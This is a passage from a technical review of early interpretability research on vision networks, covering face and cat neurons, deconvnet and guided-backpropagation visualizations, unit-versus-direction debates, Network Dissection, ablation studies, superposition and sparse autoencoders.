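A more serious problem is that the faces and the distractors came from different collections. A neuron could score well by responding to another difference between the collections, such as how the photographs were framed. The optimized image and the lower score after training without faces are both evidence against this explanation. The cat test has the same weakness, but the body test doesn't, because its positive and negative images came from one benchmark.

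Even if we accept the figure, 81.7% accuracy is modest for something called a face detector. It also depends on how common faces are in the test. Suppose the neuron wrongly responds to 10% of the distractors. To reach 81.7% overall, it must detect about 66% of the faces. In 1,000 random patches of video, of which 30 contain faces, it would respond to about 20 of the faces and to 97 patches without one, so more than four in five of its responses would be false alarms. A neuron can thus be clearly selective for faces and still respond mostly to other things when faces are rare.

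Selectivity also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for anything. One could test this by setting the neuron's activation to zero and seeing what the network then gets wrong, but Le and colleagues did not. During their training on unlabelled images, the top layer's output did not feed into another layer.

In a separate experiment, Le and colleagues added a layer of classifiers on top of the network, trained it to recognize 22,000 ImageNet categories, and then adjusted all the weights. The network reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier result, a gain the abstract reports as a 70% relative improvement. The same network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights and learned only from labels, so unsupervised training accounts for 2.2 of the 6.5 points gained. Unsupervised training mattered more on an older version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, where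 it raised accuracy from 16.1% to 19.2%. The previous best there was 16.7%. Neither experiment shows whether the face neuron contributed.

### The cat in the newspapers

The paper is mainly about faces, and the cat neuron, the weakest of the three neurons, shares a short section with the body neuron. But the public heard mostly about the cat. Dean and Ng's (2012) post on Google's blog, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, described a neuron that had learned to respond strongly to cats and didn't mention the face neuron. It also said the network was shown YouTube "for a week", whereas the paper reports three days.

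Markoff (2012) had reported the story in the New York Times the day before, in *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*. The headline refers to 16,000 computers instead of 16,000 processor cores, although the article itself refers to processors. Markoff also wrote that the network roughly doubled the previous accuracy in recognizing objects, which overstates a 70% improvement. Silicon Republic's *Google breakthrough* (2012) went further and described a project to simulate the entire human brain. Ng was more careful in Markoff's article, where he called the comparison between the network's parameters and synapses "loose and frankly awful". According to the paper by Le and colleagues, the human visual cortex is a million times the size of the network.

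The researchers guessed that cats would be common on YouTube, collected 10,000 pictures of cat faces, and searched the trained network for the neuron that best separated them from other images. Markoff described a different order of events, writing that the network "looked for cats" and quoting Dean as saying that it "basically invented the concept of a cat". The neuron the researchers found classified about three in four test images correctly, while always answering "no" would be correct for nearly two in three. This is evidence that unlabelled frames can produce a neuron with some selectivity for cats, but a concept of a cat would require much more.

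### Other networks trained without labels

The cluster of 1,000 machines soon proved unnecessary. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained networks with a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines with graphics processors. The Register (2013) reported that they too had used 10 million YouTube thumbnails, and showed the resulting pictures of a face, an upper body and a cat. Learning to detect faces may not require a billion parameters either. Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, found face-sensitive features with a simple system based on clustering, and combined them into detectors that tolerate large shifts and changes of scale.

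Convolutional networks trained without labels gave similar results. *Object-Centric Representation Learning from Unlabeled Videos* (2016) shows the top images for six conv5 neurons, each of which seems to match one category. *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017) describes a network that learned from the ambient sound accompanying videos, and many of its object-selective units responded to people. But the same study found that a significant number of units in another network, trained without labels by a different method, were selective for position instead of objects. What the neurons detect therefore depends on the training task as well as on what is common in the images.

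## Tracing a neuron's response back to image patches: Zeiler and Fergus, 2013

Le and colleagues could list the images that most activated their face neuron, but the list didn't show which part of each image the neuron responded to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed a way to find that part. They put a photograph through a network similar to AlexNet, chose one active unit, and traced its activation back through the layers to the pixels. The result looks like a small piece of the photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the activation standing out.

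Zeiler and Fergus traced a neuron's response back to the image with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. Zeiler and others had proposed such networks in 2011 for learning without labels, but this one is not trained. It takes its filters from the trained network and applies that network's operations in reverse.

### From one activation to the pixels

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record which position held the maximum in every max-pooling neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches".
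2. Choose a unit in a convolutional layer and set all the other activations in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position recorded for its neighbourhood, with zeros everywhere else.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's filters in transposed form, which gives a reconstruction of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 down to the pixels, skipping step 3 where the network has no pooling.

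Unpooling needs the switches because max-pooling keeps a value but discards its position. Suppose a layer pools a 4 × 4 grid of activations in four separate 2 × 2 blocks. AlexNet's pooling blocks are larger and overlap. In the table, a slash separates each block's top row from its bottom row.

| Block | Activations | Maximum | Recorded position | Value from the layer above | After unpooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
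| Upper left | 1, 3 / 5, 2 | 5 | bottom left | 3 | 0, 0 / 3, 0 |
| Upper right | 0, 2 / 1, 0 | 2 | top right | −1 | 0, −1 / 0, 0 |
| Lower left | 0, 0 / 0, 0 | 0 | top left (a tie) | 1 | 1, 0 / 0, 0 |
| Lower right | 4, 2 / 3, 6 | 6 | bottom right | 2 | 0, 0 / 0, 2 |

Rectification then changes the −1 to 0. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the network's activations are never negative after ReLU, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

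In the filtering step, the deconvnet multiplies a filter by a single number and places the result as a patch, adding patches where they overlap. The final picture is therefore a sum of first-layer filters. Lee and colleagues had also visualized units as sums of filters, but in a deconvnet the photograph influences which filters go where, through the switches.

### Nine images for each channel

For each channel, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine strongest activations across ImageNet's validation images. They projected each one separately back to pixels and printed the projections beside the corresponding image patches. They wanted several examples because they noted that Erhan and colleagues' method gives no information about a unit's invariances. An earlier remedy measured the curvature of the activation around its peak, but they thought this was too simple to capture the invariances of higher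 layers. The nine examples show at least some of the variation in the patterns that strongly activate a channel.

In the layers above conv1, Zeiler and Fergus saw the following:

- conv2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours.
- conv3 captured textures, such as mesh patterns, and also text.
- conv4 was more specific to certain classes, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs.
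- conv5 responded to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs.

One conv5 channel shows why Zeiler and Fergus wanted projections as well as patches. Its nine patches seem to have little in common, but their projections pick out the grass in the background rather than the objects in front of it.

Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random subset of channels rather than picking the most attractive ones. Their descriptions still rest on visual judgement, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) considers a major limitation of visualization in general. The top nine images are also a tiny and extreme sample of what activates a channel, and Yosinski and colleagues later found a channel whose top nine are misleading.

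Zeiler and Fergus also followed the strongest activation of some channels during training. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper ones took 40 to 50. They then shifted, rescaled and rotated five images and found that small changes dramatically altered the trained network's conv1 code but affected its fc7 code much less. The predicted probabilities were stable under shifts and rescaling but generally not under rotation.

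### Repairing AlexNet's first layers

The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus find faults in AlexNet. Its first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between, and some filters were "dead". These faults were visible in the printed filters, but it took a way to picture conv2 to find aliasing artefacts, false patterns that arise when a layer samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the artefacts on conv1's step of four pixels.

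Zeiler and Fergus reduced the conv1 filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two. The new conv1 had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the artefacts in conv2 disappeared. The top-five error of a single network fell from 18.2% to 16.5% on the validation images. The paper's text reports this drop as a test result, but its table lists both figures under validation. Six networks combined had an error of 14.8% on the test set, compared with 16.4% for five of Krizhevsky and colleagues' networks trained on the same images.

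The drop can't be credited to the conv1 changes alone, because the new network also had a longer step in conv2 and full connections between channels in conv3 to conv5, where AlexNet's design for two graphics cards had left some out. After noticing that a few first-layer filters dominated during training, Zeiler and Fergus also scaled down any filter whose weights grew too large. The pictures suggested where to look for improvements, but testing the diagnosis fairly would require changing only the filter size and step in conv1.

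### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by moving a grey square over three test images. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct label, the most probable label, and the total activation of the conv5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

In a picture of a Pomeranian, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face reduced both the channel's activation and the probability of "Pomeranian", and if a ball remained visible, the network's prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture labelled "car wheel", the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the prediction depended most on the wheel. In a third picture, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the prediction of "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. The most active channel in a layer is thus not always the most important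 for the prediction.

A channel's activation fell when a grey square covered the projected region, and Zeiler and Fergus took this as confirmation that the projections were accurate. The test confirms the location but not the finer detail, because the square is much coarser than the lines in a projection, and a plain crop of the same region would pass the same test. None of the three examples used the grass channel, where covering the grass would have tested the most surprising interpretation.

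In a second experiment with covered images, included in the 2013 version of the paper, Zeiler and Fergus masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and checked whether a layer's activations changed in the same directions for every dog. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. At conv5, the score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed masks. The network had apparently learned some correspondence between parts of different dogs, although it was trained only on whole-category labels. At fc7 the difference nearly vanished, with scores of 0.068 to 0.069 for the facial parts and 0.073 for random masks.

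### Backpropagation with a different rule for ReLU

The deconvnet is closely related to the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compared the two layer by layer. Backpropagation through a convolution also applies the flipped filters, and backpropagation through max-pooling also sends each value to the position of the maximum. Only the ReLU step differs. Write x for the number that entered the ReLU on the way up, and r for the value that arrives on the way down:

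- Backpropagation passes r on if x > 0, and otherwise passes on zero.
- The deconvnet passes r on if r > 0, and otherwise passes on zero.

In the 2014 published version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge the similarity and add that they also skip AlexNet's rescaling step when tracing a response back to the image. In a footnote, they report that they tried backpropagation's rule for ReLU and that it produced "significantly less clear" pictures.

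An entry of the gradient measures a pixel's effect on the activation. The deconvnet's output looks clearer but has no such definite meaning. Negative values that arise on the way back to the pixels belong to units that would reduce the chosen unit's activation if they became more active. The deconvnet drops these values, so its output leaves out what inhibits the chosen unit.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, found that the deconvnet relied heavily on the switches. They trained an ImageNet network that has no switches because it shrinks its grids with convolutions instead of max-pooling. Without an input image, the deconvnet could still visualize the filters of the first three layers, but for higher layers it produced no sharp, recognizable structure. They argued that units in higher layers are too invariant for any single pattern to represent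 them, so a reasonable reconstruction has to depend on a particular image.

Their solution, guided backpropagation, passes r on only if both x and r are positive. The pattern of active and inactive ReLUs then carries the information about the image that the switches would otherwise supply. Applied to the four recorded positions in the pooling example, the rules give:

| Block | Activation | Value arriving (r) | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
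|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Upper right | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower right | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Guided backpropagation gave sharper pictures than the deconvnet, even in CaffeNet, which had max-pooling from the start.

### Pictures that hardly depend on the neuron

The sharpness of a picture could come from the photograph rather than the unit. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argued that guided backpropagation and the deconvnet mostly recover the input image, regardless of what the network has computed from it. They started with a small convolutional network that had random weights and so had learned nothing, and showed that with enough filters, guided backpropagation from any class score returns approximately the input image.

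Adding together the filters that a patch activates can reproduce the patch. For example, if a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two filters give a positive sum, so only they are active. They add up to (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch, because they have the same weight on the first pixel and opposite weights on the second. With many random filters, the active ones also all point partly in the patch's direction, and the rest of their weights cancel out.

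Guided backpropagation sums only the active filters and never gives them negative weights, so it reconstructs each patch in its original position. The plain gradient also sums only the active filters, but it gives them both positive and negative weights, and the result is noise. A deconvnet without pooling also produces noise because it sums both active and inactive filters. With max-pooling, most switches point to active units, so the deconvnet recovers the image too.

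In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a deeper ImageNet network. For each of 10,000 images, they used each method to make pictures for two randomly chosen class scores and measured the distance between the two pictures. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. The gradient picture changed substantially, while the pictures from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

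These tests used class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus projected units in the convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already tested both kinds of unit in AlexNet, in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). They kept the switches and ReLU patterns from one image and replaced the most active unit with another unit, or with a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely changed, particularly in fc8 but also just after conv5. Even the plain gradient, which Nie and colleagues considered sensitive to the class, behaved this way. The two findings may be compatible, since two noisy pictures can differ a lot pixel by pixel and still highlight the same object.

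Later work has mostly supported the objection. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined eight methods that modify backpropagation, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, and found that the results of all but one didn't depend on the weights of later layers. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), guided backpropagation pictures look similar even after all the network's weights have been randomized. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a different theory of why such pictures are readable, but accepts that they are insensitive to randomized weights.

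The best defence of Zeiler and Fergus's display is Mahendran and Vedaldi's point that a photograph which strongly excites a neuron already represents that neuron, even without a deconvnet. If nine patches from different photographs all contain dog faces, that is evidence about the channel even if the projections add little. The interpretation of the grass channel is less secure because it depends on the projections.

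### One neuron, one image

Like activation maximization, the deconvnet starts from a neuron, but it explains that neuron's response to a particular photograph. Springenberg and colleagues note that, because the switches come from an image, the result doesn't directly show what the neuron has learned. This dependence on an image brings the method close to input-level attribution methods such as Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps, which use the plain gradient of a class score. Zeiler and Fergus relied on the nine images to get from single responses to a claim about the neuron.

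More images would make such a claim safer, but each projection would still visualize a single activation and leave out the joint activity of the rest of the layer. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this limitation in 2014.

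## Whether single neurons are the right thing to study: Szegedy and colleagues, 2013

Erhan, Le, and Zeiler and Fergus all picked out one unit or channel and looked for what it responds to, taking for granted that a single unit is a sensible thing to study. But the next layer works with weighted sums of many activations, and such a sum might be as meaningful as any one unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested this possibility in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and concluded that single units are no more meaningful than such sums. Erhan and Fergus, two of the paper's seven authors, had helped develop the methods that this conclusion called into question.

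The paper is better known for its second half, on adversarial examples. These are images that a network misclassifies after changes so small that people hardly notice them. The earlier argument about units takes up only a short section.

### Units and random directions

Write φ(x) for a layer's code for image x, with one entry per unit. To study unit i, researchers usually take a collection I of images that the network wasn't trained on, and find the images x′ that satisfy, or nearly satisfy,

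x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, over all x in I

The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The angle brackets mean "multiply matching entries and add up the products", so ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ is just the activation of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v:

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩, over all x in I

Such a vector is a direction in activation space, the space of all possible codes, which has one axis for each unit. In a layer with only two units, the direction (0.6, 0.8) adds 0.6 times the first activation to 0.8 times the second:

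| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Image A is the top image for unit 1 and image B is the top image for unit 2, but image C is the top image for the direction. If unit 1 responds to fur and unit 2 to pointed ears, image C may well show a cat, and the direction will look like a cat detector. If the units respond to text and grass, the direction's top images may seem to have nothing in common. This is perhaps what we should expect for a random direction in a real layer.

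Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in two networks by finding the images that activated each most strongly. For a network that classified handwritten digits, they searched the MNIST test set. (They call this network convolutional, but their list of networks has no convolutional one for digits.) For AlexNet, they searched ImageNet's validation images. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For example, one unit's top digits were 0s, 5s and 6s with a round lower stroke, while one random direction's were 2s with a loop at the lower left.

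Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a network's high layers represent meaning in the activation space as a whole rather than in individual units. They compared this with word vectors, the lists of numbers that some language systems use to represent words. Rotating all the vectors together leaves the relations between words unchanged, so a single number in a vector is unlikely to mean anything by itself. If the same is true of vision networks, then Le and colleagues' face neuron is one of many directions that would have looked just as meaningful.

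The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because the group judged by eye how much the images had in common. They gave no score and didn't use raters who were unaware which images came from units. Their captions describe one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one direction to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". A description that uses "or" in this way can be found for almost any handful of digits.

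The top images may also look alike simply because AlexNet's fc7 layer gives similar photographs similar codes, as Krizhevsky and colleagues had seen. The few images furthest along any direction may therefore have much in common even if the direction doesn't correspond to anything.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Some of the best early evidence for studying single units came from a network that recognizes places. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained a network with AlexNet's layout on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as bedroom and art gallery. The labels were for scenes, not objects, so any detector for beds or lamps must have developed because it helped the network identify scenes.

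The group asked paid online workers to describe each channel, which the group and most of the studies below call a "unit". A worker saw the 60 images that activated the channel most, each cropped to the region that activated it, then named their common theme and marked any images that didn't fit. The group added three images that clearly did not belong, which the worker had to reject before submitting. In each layer, about 60% of the channels had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their images.

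Of the 256 channels in conv5, measured after pooling, 141 detected objects. Fifteen detected buildings, nine detected people, and six detected lamps, with each of those six responding most to a particular type of lamp. The number of channels that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in the photographs (0.54). Zhou and colleagues also covered small patches of each image in about 5,000 positions to find the area that actually drives a channel. For pooled conv5 channels, this area was about 72 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical 195, so many of these channels respond to something fairly local.

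These descriptions are more trustworthy than a researcher's own impressions. But the workers never saw the top images for random directions, so the study doesn't test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that random directions look meaningful, as single units do.

### Network Dissection

Most of the same researchers made the missing comparison three years later. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, also replaced human judgement of the top images with a score calculated over a whole dataset. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to the concept. They scored each channel as follows:

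1. Run all the images through the network and find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the activation is above that threshold.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the labelled ones, adding up the counts over the images:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

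IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a channel marks 800 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 1,000, and 200 pixels are in both areas, the score is 200/1,600, or 0.125. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This is lenient, since two areas of equal size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. However, the group found that changing the threshold did not change how networks ranked. They summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts detected by at least one channel.

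To compare channels with random directions, they rotated the conv5 code of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They multiplied the 256 activations at each position by a random orthogonal matrix Q, so that each new entry measures the activation along a random direction, with all 256 directions at right angles to one another. With only two channels, say a lamp channel and a bed channel, a rotation by 45° would give one entry for lamp plus bed and another for bed minus lamp (both divided by √2). No information is lost. If f is the network up to conv5 and g is the rest, then

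g(Qᵀ(Qf(x))) = g(f(x))

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same predictions. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the rotated code should have had about as many detectors as the original. It had 80% fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations gave results in between.

The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, though the ImageNet network, which had fewer to begin with, lost fewer. When the researchers retrained the fully connected layers of a scene network on a rotated code, it reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining on the original code. A network can therefore classify about as well without interpretable channels, so accuracy alone doesn't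 explain why ordinary training produces them.

The longer version also suggests that the 2013 test came out differently because it judged directions by their top images, which makes random directions look better than they are. Some random directions, including one matched to heads, had top images that looked consistent, but these directions scored lower than a single channel over the whole dataset.

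This is good evidence that the channels of conv5 are special, but Szegedy and colleagues wrote about the last feature layer, which in AlexNet would normally be fc7. The dissection method can't test that layer because it needs a grid of positions. It also recognizes only concepts in its list of labels. Random directions are a weak baseline, since some carefully chosen direction could still match a concept better than any channel does. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a concept often aligns with a combination of several channels.

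### How many channels a class needs

A channel can match a concept better than a random direction does and still be a poor detector of it. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, set a much higher standard, under which a "grandmother cell" for cats has to respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else. It isn't enough that the ten images that activate it most all show cats.

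They studied the conv5 channels of a CaffeNet-style network, using labelled objects from 20 classes in PASCAL, another widely used image collection. For each object they kept each channel's highest activation, which gave 256 numbers. They then measured how well each channel, used alone, separated one class from the other 19. Only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a channel that came close to the standard.

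The group also measured how many channels a simple classifier needs. They trained a linear classifier for each class on all 256 channels, ranked the channels by the size of their weights, and retrained the classifier on only the highest-ranked ones. The table gives the number of channels needed to reach a given share of the performance with all 256:

| Class | Channels for 50% | Channels for 90% |
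|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Twelve of the 20 classes needed at least 40 channels to reach 90%. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that conv5 mostly uses a distributed code, in which several channels must respond together to identify a class.

Individual channels can still be meaningful. A channel that detects wheels is easy to interpret but can't distinguish a car from a bus. A network might recognize a sofa by combining dozens of channels for cushions, fabrics and armrests, each of which would pass the Network Dissection test. But the study does show that most of these classes can't be identified from a single conv5 channel.

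### Removing units

None of these tests shows whether the network uses a unit. Ablation studies test this by setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that are most selective for one class are also the most important. They measured selectivity as

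selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

They removed single units from a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, and whole channels from two convolutional networks. One convolutional network had 11 layers and was trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and the other had 50 layers and was trained on ImageNet. Selectivity hardly predicted how much damage a removal did. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage, though this was mostly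 due to the early layers. In the ImageNet network, selective channels mattered no more than others.

Other experiments in the paper supported this. Networks that had to memorize randomly shuffled labels were more sensitive to losing units than networks trained on true labels. Batch normalization, a step that standardizes activations during training and usually helps networks learn, made channels less selective. Bau and colleagues had also found fewer concept detectors in a network with batch normalization, even though its accuracy was slightly higher. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and warned that studying them, or using activation maximization, may be misleading. They noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, not features. By their measure, a wheel channel that responds equally to many kinds of vehicle would not look very selective.

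Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average performance is a poor measure of the damage from removing a unit. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, they removed a conv5 channel that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 channels, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

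A search of 365 classes for the worst damage will always find some, so the comparison with random directions is more convincing evidence. The group removed a random direction by rotating the code, setting one entry to zero, and rotating back. Removing a channel did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a random direction did. Removing a channel that was more selective for a class also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, although it did less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had reported.

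The two studies are compatible, and Zhou and colleagues present them that way. A single channel can matter a great deal to a few classes and hardly at all to the rest, but no class seems to depend on only one channel. Removing the five channels most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random channels made almost no difference. This fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that most classes need many channels.

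The specialization also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues used dropout, randomly switching off half of the conv5 channels in each training step, no single channel mattered much to any class, and far fewer channels were interpretable. Accuracy was only 2% lower. Findings about the units in one AlexNet may therefore not hold for another network, or even for the same network trained differently.

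### More features than units

Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. It isn't always obvious which units are. In the network GoogLeNet, Bau and colleagues found one channel that responded to horses and dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. The first could simply be a detector for four-legged animals, which would give it a single meaning. Bau and colleagues' score can also hide polysemantic channels, because it gives each channel only its best-matching label.

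One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents by a direction in activation space. If there are more features than units, they can't all have a unit of their own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two units:

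- red is (1, 0)
- green is (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue is (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three directions are 120° apart. The first unit's value changes with every colour, so it is polysemantic, but one can still identify the colour by taking the dot product of the code with each direction. A red input gives 1 for red and −1/2 for the other two, and a ReLU in the next layer would remove the negative values. If red and green are both present, the codes add up to (1/2, √3/2), which gives a weaker but still correct signal of 1/2 for each of them and −1 for blue. If all three colours are present, the codes cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. This is plausible for photographs, since most contain no lamp, no horse and no text.

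*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that polysemantic units alone don't prove superposition. The rotation experiment shows why, since turning a lamp channel and a bed channel by 45° gives two channels that each mix lamps with beds, even though there are only two features for two units. Polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model.

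A result from Bau and colleagues is relevant here, though they weren't testing superposition. They removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and increased the number of conv5 channels from 256 to 768. The new network had many more unique detectors and nearly the same accuracy, as we would expect if 256 channels had been too few for the features the network could use. Increasing the number of channels to 1,024 or 2,048 didn't add significantly more unique detectors, so either there were no more useful concepts for the network to detect or something else was limiting it.

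If a channel mixes several concepts, it may be possible to separate them. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hesse and colleagues did this in 2025 for a convolutional network by splitting a polysemantic channel into several channels with one concept each. Their method uses the fact that different concepts activate the channel through different patterns of activation in earlier layers.

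### Learning the directions

If superposition is real, neither side of the 2013 argument was quite right about where to find features. Each feature has a particular direction, which a random vector will almost certainly miss. There are also more of these directions than units, so no rotation of the code can give each feature its own axis. Later researchers therefore learn the directions from the activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder.

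Unlike Le and colleagues' network, this kind of sparse autoencoder takes in another network's activations. Its encoder turns them into a much longer list of numbers, h, and its decoder tries to rebuild them from h. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the training objective, which in the notation used above is

minimize the average of ‖φ(x) − decode(h)‖² + λ‖h‖₁, with h = encode(φ(x))

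Like Le and colleagues' objective, this one balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in h, which pushes most entries to zero for any one input. In the usual design, the decoder adds up one direction for each active entry. Researchers treat each entry as a learned feature and study its top images as they would a unit's.

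*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, directly compares 100 random learned features with 100 random units from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The features were significantly more interpretable on average, while the units typically responded in several unrelated contexts. This doesn't establish the same for vision networks. In conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet, human raters accepted a description for about three-quarters of the channels (194 of 256), so learned directions have less room to improve on single channels there.

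Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to vision models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes using them to find object parts, textures and other concepts. Researchers have also developed better ways to measure how much a set of images has in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a feature by comparing pairs of images from a large, varied collection, giving more weight to images that activate the feature strongly. A feature scores high if the images that activate it resemble one another. With this method, researchers don't have to pick an arbitrary number of top images.

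Other tests give people a task instead of asking for their impressions. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes a procedure in which participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, then pick which of two new images also activates it strongly. Anyone who has learned nothing from the images will be right half the time, a baseline that the 2013 comparison lacked. One study ran the procedure on 80 features from each of nine models and found that more capable models were not necessarily more interpretable. A later automated version found that the differences between models came mainly from a minority of highly uninterpretable units, which it linked to superposition.

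Learned features need the same controls as units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores can fail to separate trained language models from untrained ones. A high score may reflect the data or the scoring method rather than anything the network has learned. Coherence among the images that most activate a feature also doesn't show that the feature affects the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about vision models and cites work calling for experiments in which researchers change a feature and observe the effect, much as the ablation studies did with channels.

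Single units also still have a practical advantage because they need no further training. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) studies models that control robots, for which open data are scarce. Sparse autoencoders need a lot of data, and their results vary with the dataset, so the researchers used single units instead.

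## Recovering an image from a layer by optimization: Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015

Mahendran and Vedaldi asked how much of a photograph they could reconstruct from a layer's entire code. Their results don't depend on the dispute over whether units or directions are the meaningful parts of that code. The method uses only the distance between two codes, which stays the same when both are rotated in the same way. Bau and colleagues' rotated AlexNet, which had lost most of its interpretable channels, would therefore give the same reconstructions as the original.

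A classifier should discard some of the information in a photograph. If it recognizes a flamingo wherever the bird stands, its upper layers may not record the exact position, in which case many images, called pre-images, have nearly the same code. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed several pre-images for each code because the differences between them show what the code does not specify.

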